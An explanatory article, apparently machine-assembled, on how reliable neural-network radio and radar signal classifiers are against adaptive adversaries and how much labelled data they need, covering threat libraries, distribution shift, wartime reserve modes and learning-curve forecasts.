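# Reliability of learned radio and radar signal classifiers against adaptive adversaries

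## What does a learned signal classifier do, and what can an adversary change?

A signal classifier assigns a received radio or radar signal to a class, such as a type of modulation, a type of radar or one individual transmitter. Engineers long built classifiers from hand-written rules, but many now train neural networks on labelled recordings. Armed forces use classifiers to tell threatening transmitters from friendly and neutral ones, and civilian radio systems use them to find room in crowded bands. Developers usually judge a trained network on a test set of recordings kept out of training. These recordings typically come from the same receivers, places and transmitters as the training data. An opponent who controls a transmitter has no reason to send only signals that resemble those recordings, so accuracy on the test set may not predict accuracy on the signals the opponent picks.

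### From antenna to label

When a radar pulse reaches a receiver, the antenna turns the wave into a small voltage. The receiver filters and amplifies this voltage, shifts it to a lower frequency and measures it at regular intervals. Each measurement yields two numbers, I (in-phase) and Q (quadrature), together called an I/Q sample. They give the wave's amplitude at that instant, √(I² + Q²), and its phase, which is the angle of the point (I, Q) measured from the positive I-axis. A receiver that takes 20 million samples a second records a one-microsecond pulse as 20 I/Q samples. The samples also contain noise, reflections and distortion added by the receiver.

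Many of the systems surveyed in *The RFML Ecosystem* (Wong, Clark and colleagues, 2020) feed these raw samples straight into a neural network. Some designers first convert the samples into a waterfall plot, an image with time on one axis, frequency on the other and brightness showing power, so that they can use networks built for photographs. Radar receivers often reduce the data much further. A pulse processor measures each pulse and writes a pulse descriptor word, a short record of the pulse's arrival time, frequency, width, amplitude and sometimes direction. A receiver picks up many radars at once, so software has to sort these records by emitter to reveal each radar's pulse repetition interval (PRI), the time between the starts of successive pulses.

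The choice of input limits what a classifier can use. If the pulse descriptor words given to a network have no entry for modulation inside the pulse, the network cannot use that modulation to separate two radars that otherwise look alike, and an adversary gains nothing by altering it.

Whatever the input, the last layer of the network produces one number z for each class. A normalised exponential, usually called softmax, then turns these numbers into scores:

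p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the outputs for three radar types are 4, 2 and 1, the scores are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the system reports the first type. The scores always add up to one across the classes in the training data, so a score of 0.84 means that the first type fits much better than the other two. It doesn't show whether any of the three fits well. Casterline, Watkins and colleagues (2022) explain in *Applications of Machine Learning for Electronic Warfare Emitter Identification and Resource Management* that a network trained only to classify modulation can never answer with a class outside its training labels. To add a class, engineers must collect and label new examples, then retrain the network.

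### Three kinds of label

Modulation classification identifies how a signal carries information, for instance by changes in phase or frequency. In the older method, an expert picks features that statistically separate the modulations, and a relatively simple algorithm sorts signals by those features. Neural networks instead learn the features from data. Wong and colleagues regard modulation classification as arguably one of the most mature uses of machine learning in radio.

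Radar recognition identifies the type of radar that is transmitting or its mode, which is a way of operating suited to one job. The handbook page *Radar Modes* describes terrain avoidance, in which an aircraft's radar points down at a fixed angle and sweeps the ground just ahead at short range. In ground mapping, the same radar may process its echoes to highlight rivers and roads. The mode can matter more than the type to a pilot in the radar's beam, because a switch from searching to tracking may mean that a missile is on its way.

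The third task, specific emitter identification or radio fingerprinting, aims to recognize the individual transmitter. Small manufacturing flaws, such as an imbalance between the I and Q channels or a slightly non-linear amplifier, leave consistent traces in the signal, which differ even between consecutive units of the same model. According to Wong and colleagues, military transmitters are often harder to fingerprint than cheap consumer devices because better hardware has fewer flaws. A modulation classifier has to learn to ignore these same flaws.

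The tasks also differ in what an adversary can easily change. An adversary can change a modulation or a PRI by changing the transmitter's settings. An amplifier's quirks are probably harder to change at will, although the adversary can replace the transmitter.

### Matching against a threat library

Military aircraft carried signal classifiers well before neural networks became practical. A radar warning receiver scans the frequency bands that hostile radars use, measures the pulses it detects, groups them by emitter and compares each group with a threat library, a stored table of known radars and their parameters. A hypothetical entry might be: frequency 9.0 to 9.2 GHz, pulse width 0.8 to 1.2 microseconds, pulse repetition interval 0.9 to 1.1 milliseconds. If a group of pulses falls within all three ranges, the receiver displays the symbol for that radar. Casterline and colleagues point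 out that this works only if somebody has observed the signal before and knows its characteristics.

Much of the work is therefore keeping the library current. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020), count any change in how a threat system operates or in its electromagnetic signature as a threat change, which may require new look-up tables, libraries or sorting routines. Analysts must first decide whether an odd recording shows a new capability, a malfunctioning radar or an artefact of the collection equipment. The doctrine also allows geographic tailoring, in which a force loads fewer threats for a particular region. This saves processing time and reduces ambiguous displays, so the entries in a full library evidently overlap. The F-35 fighter carries its library in mission data files, and Aviation Week's *Rapid Electronic Warfare Update System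 Set For F-35 Test* describes a plan to cut update times from days or weeks to hours.

Suppose the radar in the invented entry changes its PRI to 1.15 milliseconds. This is outside the stored range, so a strict library finds no match. A neural network has no such strict limits and may well still identify the radar, because the rest of the signal fits. This tolerance is the main attraction of learning, but it has a drawback. *Cognitive RF Systems* (Haigh, 2026) states the general point that a learned model produces a prediction for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. A library can fail by finding no match, which at least alerts an operator to an unknown signal, whereas a plain neural network fails by giving a wrong label, perhaps with a high score. An engineer can also read a library and list what it covers, but a network's weights contain no such list.

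### Four ways to describe a change

The training distribution is the probability distribution P(x, y) that produced the training examples, where x is the received signal and y is its class. It depends on the receivers, the locations, the transmitters and their settings, and on how often each occurred. Suppose a team trains a network on five modulations recorded over a cable in a laboratory, with one receiver and signal-to-noise ratios (signal power divided by noise power) from 0 to 20 decibels. Those conditions define the training distribution, and a test set from the same recordings measures accuracy on that distribution. A signal from a different distribution is called out-of-distribution (OOD).

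Under covariate shift, signals of known classes look different, so P(x) changes, but the rule linking signal to class, P(y | x), stays the same. The laboratory team encounters this shift when it takes the classifier outdoors. Wong and colleagues note that laboratory training normally assumes plain white noise, whereas real channels add reflections, interference from other transmitters and the effects of motion. A phase-modulated signal that reaches the antenna along three paths is still phase-modulated, but its samples no longer resemble the ones from the cable.

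Open-set recognition is the task of classifying signals from known classes while rejecting signals from classes never seen in training. A softmax classifier trained on five modulations will assign a sixth to one of those five, whereas an open-set system should report that it belongs to none of them. Whether a new signal counts as covariate shift or as a new class depends on what the classifier is labeling. If a known radar starts using an unfamiliar mode, the change is covariate shift for a classifier of radar types but a new class for a classifier of modes.

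An adaptive adversary chooses signals in response to what the classifier does or what the adversary believes it does. Human listeners faced such opponents long before neural networks did. When the US Air Force's Wild Weasel crews hunted the radars of surface-to-air missile sites, the missile operators adapted, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With Waveforms and Wits*. They sent phony signals, and they fired towards an aircraft with the tracking radar off, switching it on only at the last moment to correct the missile's course.

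Those two tricks affect a classifier differently. The late switch-on leaves the tracking signal unchanged but shortens the time available to recognise it. A phony signal, if the imitation is good enough, changes P(y | x), the probability of each class given the signal, because the same x now comes sometimes from a missile radar and sometimes from a decoy. More training recordings of the genuine radar would not help, so the defender needs another clue, such as direction or location. An adversary can also use only familiar signals, choosing the ones that the classifier most often confuses. It can identify them by observation or by probing, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff define as sending radiation into an opponent's systems to learn how they function.

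### What the transmitter can reach

The reachable signal set contains all the signals that an adversary's equipment can transmit while still doing its job. The equipment's frequency range, power, bandwidth and timing limit what it can transmit. The signals must also still allow a radar to find its target or a radio to deliver its messages. Training coverage is the part of the reachable signal set that the training data represent.

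For radar, some of the limits follow from the speed of light, c. Two objects at slightly different distances return two echoes, and if the distances differ by ΔR the echoes arrive 2ΔR/c apart, because the wave travels out and back. A signal of bandwidth B can separate echoes about 1/B apart in time, which gives the range resolution

ΔR = c / (2B).

A radar with 10 MHz of bandwidth has a range resolution of 15 metres. An opponent's radar that must separate two aircraft 15 metres apart in range therefore needs about 10 MHz of bandwidth, however its designers disguise the waveform.

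The PRI limits how far a radar can measure without confusion. An echo that arrives after the next pulse has left looks like a close echo of that second pulse, so the greatest unambiguous range is

R = c × PRI / 2.

A PRI of 1 millisecond gives an unambiguous range of 150 kilometres, so it is the shortest PRI for a radar that searches to that distance with a single fixed interval. Measuring high speeds, however, requires a shorter PRI. A radar that compares phase from pulse to pulse can measure speeds without ambiguity only up to λ/(4 × PRI) in either direction, where λ is the wavelength. At 10 GHz, where the wavelength is 3 centimetres, a 1-millisecond PRI allows 7.5 metres per second. To cover an aircraft approaching at 250 metres per second, the radar would need a PRI of 30 microseconds, which would reduce its unambiguous range to 4.5 kilometres. Designers can partly avoid this trade-off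 by alternating between several PRIs and comparing the results, so the limits apply mainly to simple waveforms. Even so, a radar's settings constrain one another, and a defender who knows what the radar is used for can rule out many combinations without ever having recorded it.

An adversary's communications signal is also constrained by the need to carry a message. A link with bandwidth B and signal-to-noise ratio S/N carries at most B log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second, so 1 MHz of bandwidth with equal signal and noise power allows at most 1 megabit per second. The intended receiver must also be able to decode what arrives. Wong and colleagues argue that this limits an attacker who adds a small disturbance to a signal to mislead a classifier, because a disturbance strong enough to still work after transmission tends to corrupt the message too. They expect attackers to find subtler methods. A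 decoy has no message to deliver, so an adversary can choose from a wider range of signals for it.

Some apparent limits on radar signals apply only to older hardware. The training text *EW Tutorial* advises that a warning receiver can normally concentrate on pulses between 0.1 and 1 microsecond, because radars that guide weapons need short pulses for precision, while search radars need long ones for energy. This reasoning holds for a plain pulse. One lasting 0.1 microseconds has a bandwidth of roughly 10 MHz and a range resolution of 15 metres. But a radar can also sweep the frequency during a long pulse and compress the echo in processing, which combines the energy of a long pulse with the resolution of a short one. Precise radars therefore still need wide bandwidth, but they no longer need short pulses. A classifier trained on radars that followed the pulse-width rule could easily learn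 to depend on it.

### Programmable transmitters and reserve modes

Software-defined transmitters can send a wider range of signals than older equipment because they generate waveforms by program instead of in fixed circuits. In early radars, each operating frequency needed its own bulky tube electronics. BAE Systems' *Software-Defined 5th Generation Threat Emulation & Jamming* describes one user-programmable unit that covers 900 MHz to 18 GHz and offers frequency and phase modulation within the pulse, two kinds of data keying, and noise. The unit is a threat emulator for exercises and the figures come from its maker, so they illustrate what one programmable unit can send but don't establish what any particular adversary's radar can do.

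A modern radio-frequency transceiver has more than 1,000 controllable parameters, according to Haigh. Even ten parameters with ten settings each give ten billion combinations, and a million recordings, each of a different combination, would cover only one in ten thousand of them. The sampling problem is smaller in practice than this count suggests, because the mission rules out many combinations and networks generalise between neighbouring settings. How far they generalise beyond the recorded range has to be measured.

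Recordings lack part of the reachable set because forces deliberately keep some modes, called wartime reserve modes, unused in peacetime so that nobody can record them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define these as characteristics and procedures that help in combat if opposing commanders do not know or understand them beforehand, but that those commanders could exploit or neutralise if they did. In *Improving the Capabilities of Cognitive Radar & EW Systems*, the measuring-equipment maker Rohde & Schwarz states that such modes may include new frequencies, modulations, PRIs and frequency-hopping schemes, and that a static library has nothing to match them against. JED's *Testing Cognitive Radar Systems* (2022) gives nearly the same account, but Rohde & Schwarz sponsored that article and sells products in this area, so it is not independent confirmation. The official definition is stronger evidence,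 and it is enough to establish that the problem applies to learned classifiers too.

Collecting more data shrinks ordinary gaps in a data set, but ten more years of peacetime recording may do nothing to fill a gap that an opponent maintains deliberately. The defender also cannot count on learning quickly once fighting starts because, as Haigh warns, a rare mode may be lethal before anyone has observed it several times. Physics does limit the signals the defender must prepare for to a large but bounded set, since a reserve mode for a 150-kilometre search radar must still meet the range and resolution requirements of that job.

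Let a(s) be the probability that the classifier is right on signal s. Test accuracy estimates the average of a(s), weighting each signal by how often it occurs in the recordings. Operational reliability, the probability of a right answer on a signal met in use, instead weights each signal by how often it occurs in use. This distribution of signals is called the operational profile, and an adaptive adversary controls part of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier is right on 98 per cent of signals in recorded modes and on 20 per cent of signals in a reserve mode. If the adversary uses the reserve mode for 5 per cent of transmissions, reliability is about 94 per cent. If the adversary uses it for 80 per cent, reliability drops to about 36 per cent. Accuracy on a test set made from peacetime recordings would be 98 per cent in both cases.

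## How much labelled data does a signal classifier need?

A classifier must recognise the signals its developers recorded before its failures on unrecorded ones become the main concern. This requires labelled examples, which take a lot of work to collect in radio because somebody must find or operate a transmitter, receive its signal and establish what it was. Developers would like to know in advance how many recordings they need for a given accuracy. *The Importance of Data in RF Machine Learning* (2022), a Virginia Tech dissertation, calls the literature's answers insufficient. The best available guide is the learning curve, a plot of accuracy on a fixed test set against the number of training examples.

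### The shape of the curve

To draw a learning curve, developers keep the network and the training procedure fixed, train on 1,000 examples, then 10,000, then 100,000, and test each resulting network on the same held-out signals. When the training set is small, the result depends partly on which examples happen to be in it, so careful developers train on several random subsets of each size and average the results, as *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026) does for motion sensors.

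The curve looks simplest when the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of n, the number of examples, so that each equal step means ten times more data. Over much of the range, accuracy then rises in nearly a straight line. The log-linear fit is

A(n) = a + b log₁₀ n,

where b is the gain from a tenfold increase. A doubling gains about 0.3b. If b is 12 percentage points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples gains 12 points, and so does going from 1 million to 10 million, although the second step costs a thousand times as many recordings.

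The straight line must fail eventually, since accuracy cannot pass 100 per cent. A log-sigmoidal fit allows for the bend:

A(n) = A₀ + (A_max − A₀) / (1 + exp(−k(log₁₀ n − m))).

Here A₀ is the accuracy of a network that has learned nothing, A_max is the maximum accuracy, m is the midpoint of the rise between them and k sets its steepness. The curve is almost straight around m, so results from that region fit either formula about equally well. The two formulas give different predictions near A_max, where developers usually want to operate.

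Outside radio, researchers more often track error than accuracy. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) reports that the error of neural networks falls as a power of the data volume, whereas practice in a uniform environment produces an exponential curve. It links the power law to environments with many rare situations. Radio is plausibly such an environment, because a few recordings will usually include a typical signal, but it may take a great many to include a weak one with a large frequency error and a strong reflection. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, presents them as more ill-behaved than researchers had thought, which is a reason for caution about any extrapolation.

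### A first estimate from simulated signals

O'Shea, Roy and Clancy (2017) made an early measurement for radio in *Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*. They simulated 24 analogue and digital modulations and trained a network of about 236,000 adjustable weights on sets of 1,000 to 2 million examples in total across all classes. At high signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), accuracy stayed close to guessing until the set reached 4,000 to 8,000 examples. It then improved by 5 to 20 per cent with each doubling up to about 1 million. Increasing the set from 1 million to 2 million examples gave no significant improvement, and accuracy ended at roughly 95 per cent.

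Guessing among 24 classes gives an accuracy of about 4 per cent. From that baseline, accuracy rose by an average of about 13 percentage points with each of the seven doublings from 8,000 to 1 million examples, or about 43 points per tenfold increase. This range corresponds to a few hundred examples per class at the low end and about 42,000 at the high end.

The figure of 42,000 examples per class applies to strong signals from one simulator, and the curve may flatten as much because of the simulator as because of the task. *Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification* (2022) reports training two EfficientNets, networks designed for images, on the public RadioML 2018 data set. The smaller one immediately overfitted, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. Adding artificial variations of the examples delayed this, but the larger network then did no better than the smaller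 one. The paper's explanation is that modern networks can learn more than this data set contains. A curve can therefore flatten because the data lack variety, in which case more examples from the same source won't help.

### Two million recordings per class

Clark and Michaels (2022), in *Quantifying and Extrapolating Data Needs in Radio Frequency Machine Learning*, measured the curve on signals transmitted outdoors. The journal version, *Training from Zero* (Clark and Michaels, 2024), describes the site. Two software-defined radios at Virginia Tech's Kentland Farms transmitted known waveforms over four months, on one path of about 110 metres with a clear line of sight and another of about 1 kilometre with natural obstacles. This produced more than 2.1 million examples per class, each 1,024 I/Q samples long.

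Clark and Michaels set three tasks. The three-class task separates two-phase modulation (BPSK), four-phase modulation (QPSK) and noise. The five-class task adds 16-QAM and 64-QAM, which carry information in 16 or 64 combinations of amplitude and phase. The ten-class task also adds analogue amplitude modulation, analogue frequency modulation and three kinds of frequency-shift keying.

For each task, they trained the same network design on three kinds of data. Recorded data consisted of unaltered recordings from the farm. Synthetic data came from software, which added noise, frequency errors and sampling-rate errors in proportions estimated from the recordings. Augmented data consisted of recordings to which software had added more disturbances of the same types. They tested every network on the same set of farm recordings, none of which were in the training data.

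For ten classes, the log-linear fit gives 81 per cent accuracy at 1 million recorded examples per class and 90 per cent at 5.25 million. Augmented data give 76 per cent at 1 million and need 7.04 million for 90. Synthetic data give 20 per cent and never reach 90. The journal version repeats these figures. The slope for recorded data follows from the two points on its line:

b = (90 − 81) / log₁₀(5.25) = 9 / 0.72 ≈ 12.5 points per tenfold increase.

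The same calculation for augmented data gives about 16.5 points. The augmented line starts lower but climbs faster, so the two lines would cross near 18 million examples per class, at about 97 per cent. No network in the study trained on close to that many examples, and the crossing is probably an artefact of extending straight lines into a region where both curves must bend.

The figure of 5.25 million is an extrapolation, since the campaign recorded less than half as many examples. At 2.1 million the line gives 85 per cent. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Training Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Radio Frequency Systems* (Clark, Hauser and colleagues, 2020), used what appear to be the same recordings and the same type of network, but found a slope of 14.6 points. Its line reaches 90 per cent at about 2 million examples per class. Clark and Michaels also note that a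 log-sigmoidal curve fitted to earlier ten-class results needed roughly ten times as much data to reach 90 per cent as the straight line did. Plausible estimates for one site and one pair of radios therefore range from 2 million to about 50 million recordings per class.

In the earlier study, Clark and colleagues found that networks trained on simulated signals with realistic noise levels and frequency errors learned them very easily and did well on synthetic tests. On recordings, the same networks were generally no better than twice as accurate as guessing, and for ten classes accuracy fell slightly, by about 0.1 points per tenfold increase in training data. The simulation left out the propagation path and the imperfections of the two radios, so generating more examples from it could not add these effects, though a better simulation might include them.

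Augmentation did far better because it starts from real recordings, which already include the effects of the signal path and the hardware. The choice of disturbances also mattered. At 1 million examples per class, the earlier ten-class fits give 86 per cent for recorded data, 79 per cent for augmentation matched to the measured errors and 75 per cent for augmentation over ranges that the team had assumed. Augmentation can still save field time. Clark and colleagues made up to ten variants of each recording, and at ten variants each, 7.04 million augmented examples would need about 700,000 recordings.

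O'Shea's curve reaches 95 per cent for 24 classes with 42,000 simulated examples per class, while the farm curve reaches 81 per cent for ten classes with 1 million recorded ones. The tests differed a great deal. O'Shea's figure is for strong signals, whereas the farm recordings went down to an estimated SNR of −10 decibels and were mostly below 20. They also contained frequency errors of up to a fifth of the sampling rate. The two teams used different networks as well, so we can't tell exactly how much each difference contributed to the gap.

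Slopes from other data sets are closer to the farm's. *SigNet* (2020) introduces a network that rearranges a signal into a matrix before classifying it. On a standard simulated data set, two versions of the network reached 36 and 41 per cent accuracy with about 1 per cent of the training data, and about 57 per cent accuracy with just under 15 per cent of the training data. Accuracy therefore rose by roughly 13 to 18 percentage points per tenfold increase in training data. The competing networks lost accuracy faster as the data shrank.

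### Which classes, not only how many

More classes generally make the task harder, but in the farm results difficulty doesn't always rise with the number of classes. The table below uses the log-linear fits to recorded data from Clark and colleagues.

| Classes | Gain per tenfold increase | Accuracy at 10,000 per class | Accuracy at 1 million per class | Examples per class for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
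| 3 | 3.2 points | 88% | 94% | 48,000 |
| 5 | 9.4 points | 67% | 86% | 2.6 million |
| 10 | 14.6 points | 57% | 86% | 2.0 million |

With little data, the ten-class network performs worse than the others. At 1 million examples it matches the five-class network, and it needs slightly fewer examples per class to reach 90 per cent. This is likely because 16-QAM and 64-QAM, which noise makes almost impossible to tell apart, make up two fifths of the five-class test but only one fifth of the ten-class test. Easier signals in the ten-class test, such as analogue modulation, raise its average.

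O'Shea and colleagues saw the same pattern among their 24 classes. Their network reached 99.8 per cent accuracy at high SNR on an easier set of 11 modulations. On the full set, most errors were between closely related modulations, such as 64-, 128- and 256-QAM. *Seeing Radio* (2026) reports how accurately a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, classified pictures of radio signals. Accuracy fell as the number of candidate classes grew, mainly because the longer lists contained more members of the same modulation family.

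The number of recordings a new class needs depends on how closely it resembles other classes. A radar with a unique frequency sweep may need few examples, while one that differs from a friendly radar only in a slight irregularity of its pulse timing may need very many. Those extra examples should come from both radars, since the network has to learn the boundary between them. Average accuracy over all classes can completely hide the need for more examples. If 20 radar types each make up 5 per cent of a test set, a classifier can fail on one of them completely and still score 95 per cent.

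### Noise and signal length

Noise changes both the highest accuracy a classifier can reach and the amount of data it needs to approach that accuracy. In simulations by O'Shea and colleagues, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) at which the network recognised a modulation varied by about 18 decibels across modulation types. The network recognised analogue signals in heavy noise, but it needed much stronger signals for the dense QAM types and never classified them perfectly. Accuracy exceeded 80 per cent for every type by an SNR of about 10 decibels.

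Below a certain SNR, the received samples don't contain enough information to separate two modulations, and more training examples cannot help. Suppose a third of the test signals are so weak that even an ideal classifier would get only 40 per cent of them right. Even if it classified all the others correctly, its accuracy on the whole test would have a ceiling of 80 per cent. Clark and colleagues assumed a ceiling of 100 per cent when they fitted their bending curve, which looks optimistic for recordings that went down to −10 decibels. With a lower ceiling, high accuracy would require more data, and some accuracy targets would become unreachable.

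The noise level also affects the value of a training example. In *Fast Deep Learning for Automatic Modulation Classification*, Ramjee, Ju and colleagues (2019) mainly sought to shorten training, but their experiments also show how accuracy depends on the amount of training data. They used a simulated set of ten modulations at 20 signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs), from −20 to 18 decibels. Their best networks reached about 92 per cent accuracy at high SNR when trained on half of the set, and more than 70 per cent when trained on 3.125 per cent of it, a sixteenth as much data. Accuracy therefore fell by at most about 22 points, or about 18 points per tenfold reduction in data.

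They then kept the training sets small but chose the signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) deliberately. Training on a single well-chosen SNR, with 2.5 per cent of the data, gave higher accuracy on strong test signals than training on the slightly larger random set. For one network, training on only two high SNRs reduced accuracy at high SNR by less than 2 per cent. Examples below −10 decibels were not useful by themselves, and a network trained only on very weak signals stayed at about 10 per cent accuracy, the same as guessing.

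This saving depends on knowing the noise level the classifier will face. Without a good estimate, Ramjee and colleagues recommend spreading the examples across all noise levels, because accuracy then falls less when the noise in use differs from the noise in training. An opponent can change the power and distance of its transmissions, so any estimate for its signals is doubtful.

Longer signals help too. O'Shea and colleagues gained about 3 per cent in accuracy for each doubling of the example length, though the gains shrank once examples reached 512 to 1,024 samples. Doubling the length doubles the signal energy the classifier can use, an increase of 3 decibels, and gives it more of the message's symbols. Raising the sampling rate, by contrast, adds samples without extending the observation. Ramjee's signals were sampled at about six times the necessary rate, and discarding every second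 sample improved two of the three networks on strong signals but hurt them on weak signals, where the extra samples had been helping to average out the noise.

A network tested on long recordings will therefore do worse on a radar that switches on only at the last moment, as the missile operators' radars did. If the classifier will receive short observations in use, the training set should contain them too.

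### Forecasting from a pilot set

Planners need to estimate how much data a classifier requires before they collect all of it. Clark and Michaels wanted to do this by recording a small pilot set, training networks on portions of it and extrapolating from the trend. The obvious method, extending a straight line fitted to the accuracies, underestimates the data needed. When they compared the fitted line with the measured accuracies, the errors had the same sign at both ends of the range, as happens when a straight line is fitted to a curve that bends downwards. Beyond the last measurement, the line keeps climbing while the real curve levels off, so the line predicts high accuracy with too little data.

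To address this, Clark and Michaels fitted the line to a different score. They borrowed three scores from transfer learning, the practice of adapting a network trained on one data set to another. Engineers use these scores to guess which existing network will adapt best. In *Assessing the Value of Transfer Learning Metrics for Radio Frequency Domain Adaptation*, Wong, Muller and colleagues found that two of them, LEEP and LogME, correlate well with accuracy after transfer on radio data. Clark and Michaels did no transfer learning themselves and used the scores only to measure how well a network's outputs predict the true labels of the evaluation set.

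The first score, negative conditional entropy (NCE), measures how much doubt about the true class remains once the network has answered. If j is the network's answer and k the true class,

NCE = Σ_j P(j) Σ_k P(k | j) log P(k | j).

The probabilities are frequencies counted on the evaluation set. NCE is zero when each predicted class always corresponds to a single true class, and negative otherwise. For two equally common classes and a network that errs equally often on both, NCE is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325 at 90 per cent accuracy, −0.056 at 99 per cent and −0.008 at 99.9 per cent.

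A straight line suits NCE better than accuracy because NCE flattens later. Raising accuracy from 90 to 99 per cent adds 9 points, and raising it from 99 to 99.9 adds 0.9, a tenth as much. Over the same two steps, NCE rises by 0.269 and then 0.048, so the second gain is still more than a sixth of the first.

LEEP, the log expected empirical prediction, uses the network's full set of scores instead of only its top answer. Let p_j(x) be the score that the network gives class j for signal x. One first estimates P(k | j), the probability of true class k when the network favours j, by weighting every evaluation signal by its score for j. Then, for N evaluation signals x_i with true classes c_i,

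LEEP = (1/N) Σ_i log Σ_j p_j(x_i) P(c_i | j).

A network that gives the right class a score of 0.99 does better than one that gives it 0.51, although both count as correct for accuracy.

LogME, the logarithm of maximum evidence, estimates how well a simple linear model could recover the labels from the network's outputs. It averages the probability of the labels over all plausible linear weights rather than choosing one best set, and an iterative calculation adjusts two settings, α and β, to make that average as large as possible. The score is the logarithm of that maximum, averaged over the classes and divided by the number of signals, and its highest possible value is not known beforehand.

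The forecast then takes four steps. Train networks on different amounts of data and score each on the evaluation set. Fit the line M = s log₁₀ n + d, where M is the score, s its slope and d its intercept. Next, work out the score M* of an almost perfect classifier. Clark and Michaels did this by taking the true labels, softening them slightly so that the logarithms stay finite, and adding random noise until about one answer in 100,000 came out wrong. Finally, solve the line for the quantity:

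log₁₀ n = (M* − d) / s.

On recorded data, the scores ranked the networks in nearly the same order as accuracy. For ten classes, the weighted rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.98 for NCE, 0.97 for LEEP and 0.96 for LogME. On synthetic data it was only 0.43 to 0.53, because accuracy hardly changed with the amount of data. The straight line also fitted NCE and LEEP better than it fitted accuracy in all three recorded tasks.

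The following forecasts are based on a fit to all available recordings and show how many recorded examples per class are needed for an error of one in 100,000.

| Classes | From accuracy | From NCE | From LEEP | From LogME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48.7 million | 237 million | 88.5 million | 2.5 × 10¹² |
| 5 | 394 million | 13.5 billion | 4.45 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 | 34.2 million | 514 million | 430 million | 1.6 × 10²¹ |

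For NCE and LEEP, the line's errors follow the same pattern as for accuracy but are smaller, so both still tend to underestimate the data requirement. For LogME the pattern is reversed, and the line overestimates it. The true requirement should therefore lie between the NCE and LogME forecasts. Clark and Michaels call these forecasts soft bounds because they rely on the direction of the errors and have no guaranteed probability of being right.

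For ten classes, the ends of the bracket differ by a factor of about 3 trillion. Clark and Michaels suggest that planners with little data use the midpoint on the logarithmic scale, which for ten classes is about 9 × 10¹⁴ examples per class. At the 10,000 samples a second they assume, one example and the gap after it take 0.2 seconds, so recording the ten classes one after another would take some 59 million years. Recording even the NCE number of examples would take 33 years. Clark and Michaels advise improving the network and its training before starting to collect data, which is the sensible reading of their table. An error rate of one in 100,000 is also a very strict target; at the same recording rate, the 5.25 million examples for 90 per cent accuracy would take about four months.

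The study also judged forecasts from smaller pilot sets against "true" requirements that were themselves extrapolated from the full set. Nobody recorded 514 million examples per class to check whether the error fell as predicted. A harder test would fit the scores to the first 100,000 recordings per class and predict the measured accuracy at 2 million. Until someone reports success on such a test, the method is more useful for showing that the accuracy line is too optimistic than for deciding how much data to collect.

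A team that chooses a network from results on a small pilot set can also choose the wrong one. *RFPrompt* (2026) compares ways of adapting pre-trained radio models to modulation classification, with limits of 100 to 1,600 on the training examples. At a limit of 100, the paper's own method reached 70 per cent and a rival model, SpectrumFM, reached 39. At 1,600, the paper's method had improved only to 72 per cent, while SpectrumFM reached 86.

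### Radar and individual transmitters

The evidence for radar is thinner, and the numbers are less comparable. Youssef, Schuette and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable End-to-End RF Classification*, say training sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of samples per class for 2 to 12 classes, with reported accuracies of 87 to 99 per cent. Using a multistage training method, they claim more than 99 per cent accuracy for up to 17 classes with 11 samples per class. They study radio sensing, such as identifying a target from its radar echo, rather than recognising a radar from its waveform. Eleven samples can be enough only if the examples within a class vary little, and signals from a reprogrammable radar may vary a great deal.

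*Radio-FM* (2026) covers radar waveforms directly, but it varies the size of the network rather than the amount of data. Across 15 data sets, larger networks soon stopped helping on simple modulation tasks but brought large gains on DeepRadar2022, a radar data set, and on fingerprinting individual transmitters. On one fingerprinting set, the gain without pre-training was as much as 76 per cent. A radar classifier's learning curve could therefore flatten because its network is too small, and its developers might wrongly conclude that they had enough recordings. Modulation benchmarks are a poor guide to what radar classification and fingerprinting need.

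Large collections of real signals exist where labelling is easy. *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Real-World ACARS and ADS-B Radio Signal Classification* (2019) describes 900,000 recordings of one kind of aircraft message in 3,143 classes and 13 million of another in 5,157 classes, or about 290 and 2,500 per class. These messages include the aircraft's identity, so a receiver can decode the label directly. Hostile radars don't transmit their identity, so analysts have to infer it from the radar's location, its behaviour and other intelligence, and some labels will be wrong.

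Radar counts can also mislead because a radar sends thousands of pulses a second. A recording of 10,000 pulses from one radar in one mode contains nearly the same pulse 10,000 times. Survey statisticians have a formula for such clustered data. If n examples come in groups of m, and any two members of a group have correlation ρ, then for estimating an average they are worth about

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

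independent examples. Take 1 million pulses from 100 recordings of 10,000 each, with a correlation of 0.1. They are worth about 1,000 independent pulses. Training a network is not the same as estimating an average, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it suggests recording for a minute on each of a hundred days in preference to a hundred minutes on one day. Developers should also assign whole recordings to either training or testing. If pulses from one recording end up on both sides, the network can score well by remembering that recording, and the learning curve will rise too quickly.

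### More data from the same place

The farm data have a milder form of this problem. Clark and Michaels left a gap between successive examples, but all of the millions of examples came from two radios on two paths, and the evaluation set came from the same campaign. Their curve therefore shows only how accuracy on farm recordings grows with the number of farm recordings. Every learning curve is limited in this way, because it assumes that the test signals come from the distribution that the developers are sampling. Even a small change in conditions can break this assumption. When O'Shea and colleagues took a network trained on simulated signals and tested it on real transmissions between two radios almost side by side in a laboratory, accuracy dropped from 94 to 87 per cent.

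For operational reliability R, coverage matters as well. If c is the share of signals met in use that resemble the training data, and A_out is the accuracy on all the others, then

R = c A(n) + (1 − c) A_out.

More recordings of the same modes raise only A(n). Suppose that c is 60 per cent and A_out is 20 per cent (both figures are invented), and take A(n) from the farm's ten-class line. Going from 1 million to 5.25 million recordings per class takes about 100 extra days and raises A(n) from 81 to 90 per cent, but reliability rises only from 57 to 62 per cent. Staying at 1 million and recording enough new modes to raise c to 70 per cent would increase reliability to 63 per cent.

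## Can synthetic data or pre-training replace labelled recordings?

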